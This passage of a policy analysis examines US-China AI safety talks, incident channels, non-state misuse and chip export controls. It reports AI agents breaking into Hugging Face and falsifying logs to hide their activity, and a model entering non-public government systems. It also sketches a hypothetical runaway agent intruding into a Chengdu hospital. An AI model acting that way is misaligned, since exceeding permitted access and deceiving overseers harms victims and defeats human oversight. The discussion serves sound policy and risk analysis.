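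The dialogue has moved beyond military AI. When more than 40 members met in Munich in February 2026, they concentrated on loss of control and on misuse by non-state actors, although they also discussed nuclear security, according to CISS (2026). In July, Hass said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the most pressing issues for the revived official talks seemed to be AI-enabled cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also called the 2024 official session "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different agendas. The priorities of Hass and the dialogue's members are some evidence against putting military AI first, since these people have worked on the subject for years.

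### The proposed measures, and how much trust they need

Nearly all the proposals are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notification or an exchange of doctrine, that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Kahl gives the fullest list in a reply published with Sisson's article. The measures vary considerably in how much trust they need, though he does not rank them on that basis.

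| Measure | What each side would reveal | How much it depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Common categories for AI failures, incidents and dangerous actions | Its definitions and some of its worries | Very little, because disagreements are useful to know about |
| Notice of exercises using drone swarms or other autonomous systems | Time, place and type of exercise, and perhaps safety lessons afterwards | Little for the notice, which the other side can compare with what it observes; more for the lessons |
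| Exchange of testing principles and procedures | How it checks a system, without the code | Some, because practice may not match the documents |
| Set procedures for when an uncrewed system does unintended harm | A contact and the basic facts of the incident | Little to set up, but much more to believe that the harm was an accident |
| Ways to confirm that an official message is real and not a deepfake | A method of verification | Little, because both sides can test it |
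| Human approval for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Nothing about the weapon's design | A great deal, because outsiders cannot see who approved a shot |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command and control | Nothing about either system | A great deal, because a breach might stay hidden until a crisis |

The participants disagree about whether trust has to come first. R. David Edelman, an American member, said that the dialogue is based on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other. Xiao, replying to Sisson, calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", and Sun also doubts that technical measures can work without political trust. Edelman's argument is stronger for vocabulary, notices and message checks, which benefit each side even if it distrusts the other, while Xiao and Sun's is stronger for the two pledges at the bottom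 of the table.

Qi wants a crisis channel for military AI whose only purpose is to establish whether a reported anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Officials would exchange a few facts, such as when it happened, what it affected, how confident they are about the cause and what they have done to contain it. They would leave blame for later, which suits a crisis channel because the immediate need is to stop a fault from being mistaken for an attack.

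The governments would also have to decide which military systems to discuss first. Sisson offers three ways to choose: by probability and severity, by the number of foreseeable ways a system could cause a crisis, or by how soon it will be ready. Sun prefers to start with systems close to deployment while watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly. Sun's approach is probably the most practical, since nobody can calculate the probabilities and officials already know roughly what their own forces will soon field.

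### Secrecy and unanswered calls

The main objection is that military officials have little reason to explain how their systems work. Kahl concedes much of this. The same software can serve civilian and military users, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI at all. Checking an agreement might therefore require so much access that it would expose weaknesses or help spies. China may be especially reluctant. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes Beijing as hesitant to offer the openness that arms control needs while it is trying to catch up.

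Kahl responds by proposing more limited steps. Two militaries can exchange their testing procedures without sharing code, and can agree on what a warning means without describing the system that triggered it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other no more than the United States and China do, set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. Neither step required them to hand over weapon designs.

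This reply answers the objection about designs, but the pledges on human approval and nuclear command are still hard to check. They reveal the least, which also makes them easy to sign. Exchanges on testing are more informative, but even a general account of how a navy tests its targeting software may suggest what it failed to test. The reply is strongest for crisis procedures, where each side needs to share only a few facts about an event the other can already see.

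But China has often failed to answer crisis calls. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former adviser to the US Navy's top officer told Fortune (2023), and the two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later. According to Doshi, Chinese officials also did not answer after a US reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, or during the spy balloon incident of 2023. If AI had cut decision time to minutes, a day's delay would make a crisis procedure almost useless.

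In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the two militaries' existing consultations on safety at sea. They find that US-China talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

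Regular meetings would give officers on both sides counterparts they know and can call, although political leaders could still tell them not to answer. Beijing suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Talks centred on military AI could stop in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when they would be most useful.

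## The case for starting with dangerous models and non-state actors

The agenda that US officials described in 2026, and that many Chinese experts support, concerns frontier models that could do serious harm without any military using them. A terrorist or a criminal might use such a model to prepare a cyber or biological attack. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might also break into systems without being told to. The case for starting here is that both governments want to prevent these harms. Each would like better AI than the other, but neither gains when a gang uses a model to shut down a power station. Neither can easily prevent such an attack alone if the model comes from one country and the victim is in the other.

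AI agents have already escaped control. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a month earlier an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Both accidents happened during testing, and neither is known to have affected a Chinese network. But if a company can lose control of its own agents, a government may one day have to persuade a rival that an attack from its territory was a mistake.

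### Who wants this agenda

Most of the American case has come from Bessent. After the Beijing summit, he ranked talks on "AI protocols" with trade and investment as one of the meeting's three "most important achievements", according to AI Safety China. His aims, from keeping models away from non-state actors to testing them before release, fit together, though he has not presented them as parts of one plan. Tests can show whether a model could help an attacker, good security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, and human judgment limits what a model does unprompted. The incident channel is for cases where all these measures fail.

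China's government has not publicly adopted this list. EconoTimes points out that the government's summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the English version of her September article, Xiao (2026) acknowledges that Beijing has yet to set out a clear agenda and has left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

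Chinese leaders and former officials have nevertheless spoken about the same dangers. Fu Ying's speech in Munich and Xie Feng's remarks before the Beijing summit were broad enough to cover them. Xi went further at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, when he asked countries to set up early-warning and emergency-response systems and to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Xiao reports that the conference chair's statement named terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. This is the best evidence that Beijing shares the interest, although Xi was addressing all countries rather than proposing a topic for talks with Washington.

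Xiao has set out the most detailed agenda on the Chinese side. She thinks misuse by non-state actors offers "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", and suggests that the governments name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. To address malfunctions of frontier models, she wants a joint technical group to meet regularly and compare testing methods and incident reports. She sees the main obstacles as political, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington may be unwilling to time its restrictions around the talks.

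Chinese experts were less interested in these risks when the Geneva talks took place. Geopolitechs wrote in 2024 that American experts wanted to know whether China took seriously the possibility that AI could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whereas most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI. Geopolitechs itself thought concrete research was still needed to prove that such risks existed. Later proposals by Xiao, Sun and Cai show that expert opinion in China has since changed, but it is less clear how far the government's view has changed.

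### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The paper leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its own public.

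Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the texts line by line and extracted 430 passages, labelling each by the risk or type of governance it discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

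They found strong overlap on the risks from unreliable systems and from systems whose users cannot find out how decisions are made. They found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, the risk closest to Bessent's agenda. Within that category, they described the overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear risks as quite strong, though American documents mentioned these far more often. Both sides also worried that AI could help with cyberattacks. Chinese documents showed only some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

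The two countries also tested for different things. A Chinese state-linked think tank classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration's executive order on AI addressed how much more a person could do with a model's help than with the internet alone. A model could pass the first kind of test by refusing to discuss a particular poison and still fail the second by helping a beginner plan an attack. Officials who compared only pass rates could easily misunderstand each other.

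Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that official talks cover tests for capabilities that matter to national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave reliability, where they found more agreement, to technical standards bodies. Their advice therefore depends on who has the authority to handle a subject as well as how closely the texts agree.

The comparison has some major weaknesses. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, while the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones, so part of the overlap is between the White House and Chinese firms such as Alibaba. Many of the American passages come from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. The authors also give no statistic for how consistently they labelled the passages.

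Documents cannot show how much a government cares about a subject, whether it enforces its rules or what it would tell a rival. Officials in both countries could write the same sentence about protecting model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run) while each country worries mainly about theft by the other. The authors themselves warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

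*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several joint texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, in which both governments accepted that misuse of AI or problems controlling it could pose substantial risks. A text that both signed is better evidence of agreement than two similar domestic rules, but the declaration is too general to guide negotiators' next steps.

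### What they could safely work on together

Even when two rivals share an aim, working on it together may help one harm the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four dangers of cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden way into shared software. The paper then uses argument and historical examples to assess four areas of research against these dangers.

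They judge verification and shared protocols to be easier than the other areas. Verification means technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Shared protocols include common definitions and rules for reporting incidents. They see more risk in shared infrastructure and joint work on evaluations, but do not advise governments to avoid either. Siddiqui helped to lead both this study and the document comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent. But they answer different questions, and together they help to sort the official agenda.

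| Item on the agenda | How far the 2024 documents overlapped | What joint work could put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Moderately; both sides wanted tests but tested for different things | Methods that draw out a model's full ability can also help to improve it, and cyber tests may involve secrets |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Moderately on dangerous capabilities and on cybersecurity, including the theft of weights | Little for general security standards, but a lot if companies reveal their actual defences |
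| Incident channel | Not graded as such; weakly on disclosing information about AI systems | Little for common definitions and reporting rules; more for details of a real incident |

The two governments can therefore most safely discuss what each side tests for and what result should stop a release. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work jointly, from coordination, in which each pursues an agreed goal separately. Under coordination, the two governments could agree that companies must test whether their models help with biological weapons, and each could then write its own questions. Neither would have to give the other a list of the information most useful to someone planning an attack.

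Testing methods may have become more alike since 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks have moved closer to American and British ones. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that, according to Xiao, treat AI safety as a national security matter and promote evaluating frontier models. A new comparison would need to start with those two documents.

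Other work from 2026 deals more with how to organize a response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems to gather evidence from frontier developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a chapter on ways to coordinate a response to frontier risks. The bilateral channel will need similar systems for reporting and coordination.

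### How the incident channel could work

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what either government should do after receiving an alert, or what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash would count.

The channel first needs domestic reporting, because a government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The timing of those reports matters as much as the duty to make them. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), most incidents count under California's SB 53, a state law on frontier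 models, only when there is evidence of harm. For stolen model weights, that harm must be death, injury or damage to property, and by then a warning may be of little use.

The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. If the threshold is too low, trivial alerts would make serious ones easy to miss and each side would learn a good deal about the other's companies, while too high a threshold would delay warnings until after the damage. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

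Gomez and colleagues offer a more systematic method, with eight criteria that sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call only for an alert, and those that need no international response. Three kinds of incident automatically qualify for international coordination, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They based this on the World Health Organization's rule that states must report even a single case of smallpox.

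The criteria were tested on ten incidents and variations of them. Five reached the top level, two produced an alert, and three needed no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which is close to what Bessent wants the talks to prevent. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, so they suit the hacking of a hospital better than a slowly developing plot. For a first agreement, the two governments would probably do better with a short list of events that always require a message.

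The staff would need technical knowledge and a quick way to reach people in power. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Xiao identifies an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier models best but only governments can manage a national crisis. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis channel later. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

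The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the American and Russian centres still operate around the clock, but she advises Washington and Beijing to avoid the original's limitations. Bessent and He Lifeng could negotiate a similar arrangement for AI, but trade officials could hardly run it day and night.

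*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a plan much broader and more ambitious than Bessent's version of the channel. Under this plan, the two countries would also give each other advance notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Neither government is likely to accept this soon, because the notices could reveal how fast each side was progressing.

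### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment. Shortly after midnight in Chengdu, it finds a password that a supplier left online and uses it to enter a hospital's network. By two o'clock, the staff cannot open patient records. The company notices strange traffic and shuts the agent down, but copies may still be running on machines the agent took over.

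The company would have to tell the US government. It could wait for news of injuries from Chengdu if the law required proof of injury, but it would have to report at once if the law covered any agent that had left its developer's control. A US duty officer would then compare the report with the agreed list. Under the criteria from Gomez and colleagues, a loss of developer control would justify the highest level of response before anyone had confirmed harm to a patient. But one of their test cases, which they label strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, produced only an alert, so negotiators would need to define loss of control precisely.

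The first message to Beijing could be short. It might give the time of the break-in, the network affected, the internet addresses the agent was using, whether any copies were still running, and when the next update would come. The hospital's engineers could start blocking those addresses within minutes, without needing to know how the company had trained the agent or how well it had done on other tests.

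Deciding how much to reveal about how the agent got in would be harder. A leaked password is easy to disclose, but the agent might have found an unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, including American ones. The engineers in Chengdu would need to know about the flaw, but a spy could use the same information to exploit it. The officer could send the internet addresses first, tell the software's maker about the flaw, and give Beijing the details once a fix was available. That would protect American hospitals but leave the one in Chengdu exposed for longer.

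Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A message alone could not provide that assurance, because a real attacker could also claim that the attack was an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the hospital had traced the intrusion, if it matched the hospital's records, and if it helped to stop the damage, since an attacker would have little reason to give that help.

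Even an honest warning could be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so the company would have to distinguish between findings it had confirmed using records the agents could not reach and those based only on logs. Officials could practise making this distinction in advance. In May, Xiao proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks, according to AI Safety China, and a hospital case would be a reasonable first exercise.

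If a criminal downloads a model and runs it on rented computers, the developer would see nothing to report. A channel limited to each government's own models, as Bessent described it, would suit a company's runaway agent but not an anonymous criminal. The victim's government would probably find out first, and would want to ask where the model came from and who rented the computers. To help against non-state actors, the channel would have to carry such questions as well as warnings.

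### Objections and replies

Warnings can reveal weaknesses on both sides. Beijing would learn from a message about the hospital that an American company could not contain its agent, and might also learn how capable the agent was. Beijing's reply could reveal how well Chinese hospitals detect intruders. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. The best way to limit this risk is to include in the first message only facts that the victim needs or can already see. Chan likewise suggests starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. This would reduce the exposure but not remove it, because even the fact that a company has lost control of an agent is useful to a rival.

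The sender also risks blame. A company that reports an accident may face lawsuits, and its government may face demands for compensation or even retaliation. Recent disputes also give officials reason to expect suspicion. In 2026, Xiao writes, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. An American notice about a flaw in another model could meet the same suspicion.

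Aviation offers a partial answer. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require investigators to look into near misses under a no-blame principle, so that crews have less reason to hide mistakes. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree that a warning is not an admission of responsibility and handle compensation separately. They could not stop newspapers or politicians from assigning blame, but silence is also risky. If Chinese investigators traced the intrusion themselves, the lack of a warning would make an accident look deliberate.

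State-backed hackers pose a harder problem, since they use the same tools as criminals. A government that uses AI to break into foreign networks will not report its own operations, and may not want a broad ban on the methods. Suspicion is already high. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that keeping American companies in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Siddiqui and colleagues had also found specific American concern about helping adversaries improve their cyber capabilities.

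The governments could leave out state operations and use the channel only for accidents and crime, but then either could blame its own attack on a gang. Xiao's lists offer more protection. If both governments agreed that hospitals were off limits, the rule would apply to intelligence agencies as well as criminals, and officials could call an attack unacceptable without first identifying the attacker. A state could still break the promise and deny it, so an agreement on cyber misuse is likely to work better for accidents than for deliberate attacks.

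Agreeing on biological misuse would avoid some of this difficulty. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, while no comparable treaty bans cyber espionage, so a shared rule would not require either government to give up a tool it openly claims a right to use. But testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires experts to write down what an attacker would need to know, so the tests themselves are sensitive. The two governments could agree that companies should run such tests, and perhaps on what result should block a release, while each keeps its own test questions secret.

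Chinese companies may object most to the aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Several of them release models whose weights anyone, including a terrorist, can download. Taken literally, Bessent's aim could require China to restrict open models, one of its main strengths in AI. Cai has warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI and open-source models as threats, according to AI Safety China. Open models can also help defenders. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face incident.

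The two governments could reduce the conflict by agreeing which capabilities to test for before any model is released, whether or not its weights are public. A Chinese company could then publish most of its models and hold back one that gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Both governments would have to accept the same limit, and American officials would have to resist using safety as a reason to keep out a competitor. If the governments cannot agree on downloadable models, the talks could still cover runaway agents and stolen weights, but criminals would still have an easy route to powerful AI.

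### Between traditional and non-traditional security

This agenda partly supports Wang and Zhu's view, since the governments have found it easier to schedule talks on these non-traditional threats than to negotiate limits on weapons. The agenda is less cautious than their list in one respect, because it starts with some of the most dangerous uses of AI instead of building up to them through exchanges on privacy or labelling.

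It also bypasses their division. Officials would lose the time the channel is meant to save if they first had to establish whether an accident, a gang or the US government had caused the attack in Chengdu. The main danger in the first hours is also a traditional one, since China might mistake the accident for a state attack and retaliate.

Sisson's advice about nuclear command and control shows how quickly civilian and military security can overlap. A runaway agent that disrupted a missile-warning system would turn a civilian accident into a military emergency within minutes. Civilian experts could run the channel day to day, but they would need a direct line to defence officials.

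## Chip controls, and the case for a narrow dialogue or none

All the agendas described so far depend on the two governments being able to discuss the dangers of AI without first settling their contest over the technology. China's official position casts doubt on this, because Beijing treats American limits on chips as part of the AI question. American sceptics think the contest will keep any agreement small, and that Washington should expect little more than a way to pass on warnings.

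### What Beijing asks for

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest statement of the Chinese position. It says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also supports discussions at the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

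The text names neither chips nor the United States, but US export controls are the obvious target. Washington could easily accept much of the rest, including tests based on a system's level of risk, human control over AI, and joint efforts against terrorist misuse. A Chinese negotiator can therefore present safety and access to technology as parts of one programme, and object when the Americans want to discuss only safety. Wang and Zhu did something similar when they included restraint in export controls in their civilian list.

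China took this line in Geneva in May 2024, when it protested against US "restrictions and repression", in the words of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Karman Lucero, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, explains why in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. Many Chinese experts on AI governance thought the American approach was disingenuous, or a way to lock China into second place. The risks that worried Washington seemed abstract or distant to them, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

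The complaint is strongest against proposals that would slow developers down. Suppose both governments agreed that companies must hold back each new model until it passes a long series of tests. An American company with plenty of chips could run the tests while training its next model, but a Chinese company with few chips might have to choose between the two. The rule would then widen the American lead, even though it applied equally to both countries. A warning about a runaway agent places no such burden on either country, so the complaint gives China little reason to refuse one.

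Chinese officials repeated parts of this programme in 2026. Asked on 28 September whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated China's call for a central UN role but also called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A month later, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. That would be a much bigger task for the dialogue than the one Bessent has described. In these statements, neither official made a change in chip policy or a UN role a condition for talking.

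### Narrow talks, or none

At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Chris McGuire said that the limited results of September's summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can allow, VOA reports. McGuire, a former National Security Council official who now works at the American think tank, argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that reasoning, the United States does not want to share anything that would help China, while China does not want rules that would keep it in second place.

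McGuire still thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a similarly modest goal, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson does not expect major breakthroughs either, but she thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

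A sceptic who opposed all talks would have to claim that even a warning line does more harm than good. For example, it might reveal too much about American companies' failures, or give Beijing something to suspend whenever it wanted concessions on chips. Neither McGuire nor Bresnick makes that claim.

A member of Congress could want tighter chip controls and also want a dialogue, for example so that Beijing would call if a Chinese AI agent escaped. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict Chinese access to US technology through cloud computing. When the administration issued its own rule in November, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said it showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote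 access to advanced SI chips*. His comments were about chips, so they don't show whether he supports the dialogue.

Trump's position is closest to the narrow one. At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" in place of "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing any robust regulation would also mean refusing strict rules agreed with China alone. "Globalist" seems more likely, since Trump has repeatedly rejected international governance of AI and EconoTimes also reports that he was talking about global rules.

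In the same remarks, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He met Xi that afternoon and, by China's account, proposed more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". But his opposition to global rules leaves little room for Wang Yi's proposal. Like Beijing, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted such rules. The day before, he had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

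### The rule on rented computing power

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but the companies could rent time on the same chips in another country's data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued a rule meant to close this gap. It announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated 15 November, though most news reports dated the rule to 16 November. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

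Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in US export rules, and VOA puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between buildings. The rule also covers chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

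Exports of certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. There are some exemptions, including one for certain recommendation systems that online shops and social media platforms use, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

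The press release says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue it. The Treasury's role also makes it hard for Beijing to treat chips and AI safety as separate subjects, because Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also the American official in charge of the AI talks. The rule's timing may have had little to do with the talks, however. Doshi attributes the rule to a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned the week before.

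China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also called for consultation, which left both governments a way to avoid escalating the dispute.

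Two days later, Beijing said much less. Its official account of the Shenzhen meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), records Xi's call to coordinate on AI safety but does not mention chips, the right to develop AI, or the UN. Xi did say that differences the two sides could not yet resolve "should be managed in a constructive way". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets this as a veiled reference to the new restrictions.

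### Whether chip disputes stopped agreement

The two governments argued over chips at every stage of the talks and still reached some agreement, which suggests that chip disputes do not make agreement on safety impossible.

| Meeting | State of the chip dispute | What the governments agreed on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | China protested against US restrictions | Nothing beyond the existence of risks and the need for some governance |
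| Lima, November 2024 | US restrictions remained | Humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | No settlement; in June, China had protested against a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New US rule and a Chinese threat of countermeasures | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

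The Lima agreement is the clearest evidence against the idea that chips must come first, since the two governments reached it while Washington's restrictions were still in place. China's acceptance of an AI dialogue by the end of September 2026 is further evidence. In June, its Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The lack of results from Geneva is weak evidence for Beijing's case, because it was a first meeting and the two sides came with different agendas.

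However, these agreements required little of either government. The two governments endorsed a principle, scheduled some meetings and promised a channel whose rules they had yet to write. Neither had to slow its country's AI development or reveal how it tests models. The agreements therefore don't show whether the chip dispute would block something more demanding, such as a common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The dispute may already have blocked such a proposal in private, since governments rarely announce the proposals they drop.

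McGuire's prediction has held up fairly well. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen may go beyond what McGuire thought possible, but no written text yet confirms it. Bessent also separated the agreement from the chip dispute. According to The Straits Times, he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence.

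### Does China have a reason to stay?

Greer said in September that advanced chips were not part of the AI discussions. This may disadvantage Beijing less than it seems, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted the AI agreement among the results of those talks. He Lifeng can raise chips with Bessent in a trade session and discuss AI incidents with him afterwards.

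The arrangement gives China other reasons to keep talking. The AI dialogue was part of an eight-point package that included a $30 billion reciprocal tariff cut, according to Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls, so Beijing has an interest in good relations with him. China would also benefit from the incident channel whatever happened with chips, because a hospital in Chengdu needs to know about a runaway American agent even if Chinese companies cannot buy the chips it runs on.

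A breakdown in the trade talks could also end the dialogue. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned soon after the Geneva talks that the two countries could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. Beijing's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January. If Beijing cut off mineral exports and Washington retaliated, He and Bessent would have to manage the trade fight as well as the AI dialogue. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more pressure from Congress in January, because Democrats have signalled they will push for strict controls on high-end AI chips.

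The session was planned for 27 November, less than two weeks after the new rule, so if Chinese officials attended, that would be good evidence that Beijing will discuss safety without first getting relief on chips. A broader agenda would be harder to keep separate from chip controls. If Washington asked China to hold back some of its open models, Beijing would want something in return, and access to chips is an obvious demand.

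Washington could more easily change the timing of its restrictions. Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting, but the November rule came out days before the Shenzhen summit. Washington could give Beijing notice of a new rule, or delay it by a few weeks, without changing its chip policy.

### What officials can promise

Lucero argues that the talks would face limits even if the chip dispute disappeared, because of how each country governs AI at home. American regulation is divided by sector. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, handles AI in medical products. Biden's 2023 executive order directed federal agencies but did not regulate private use of AI, probably because the administration thought it lacked the authority.

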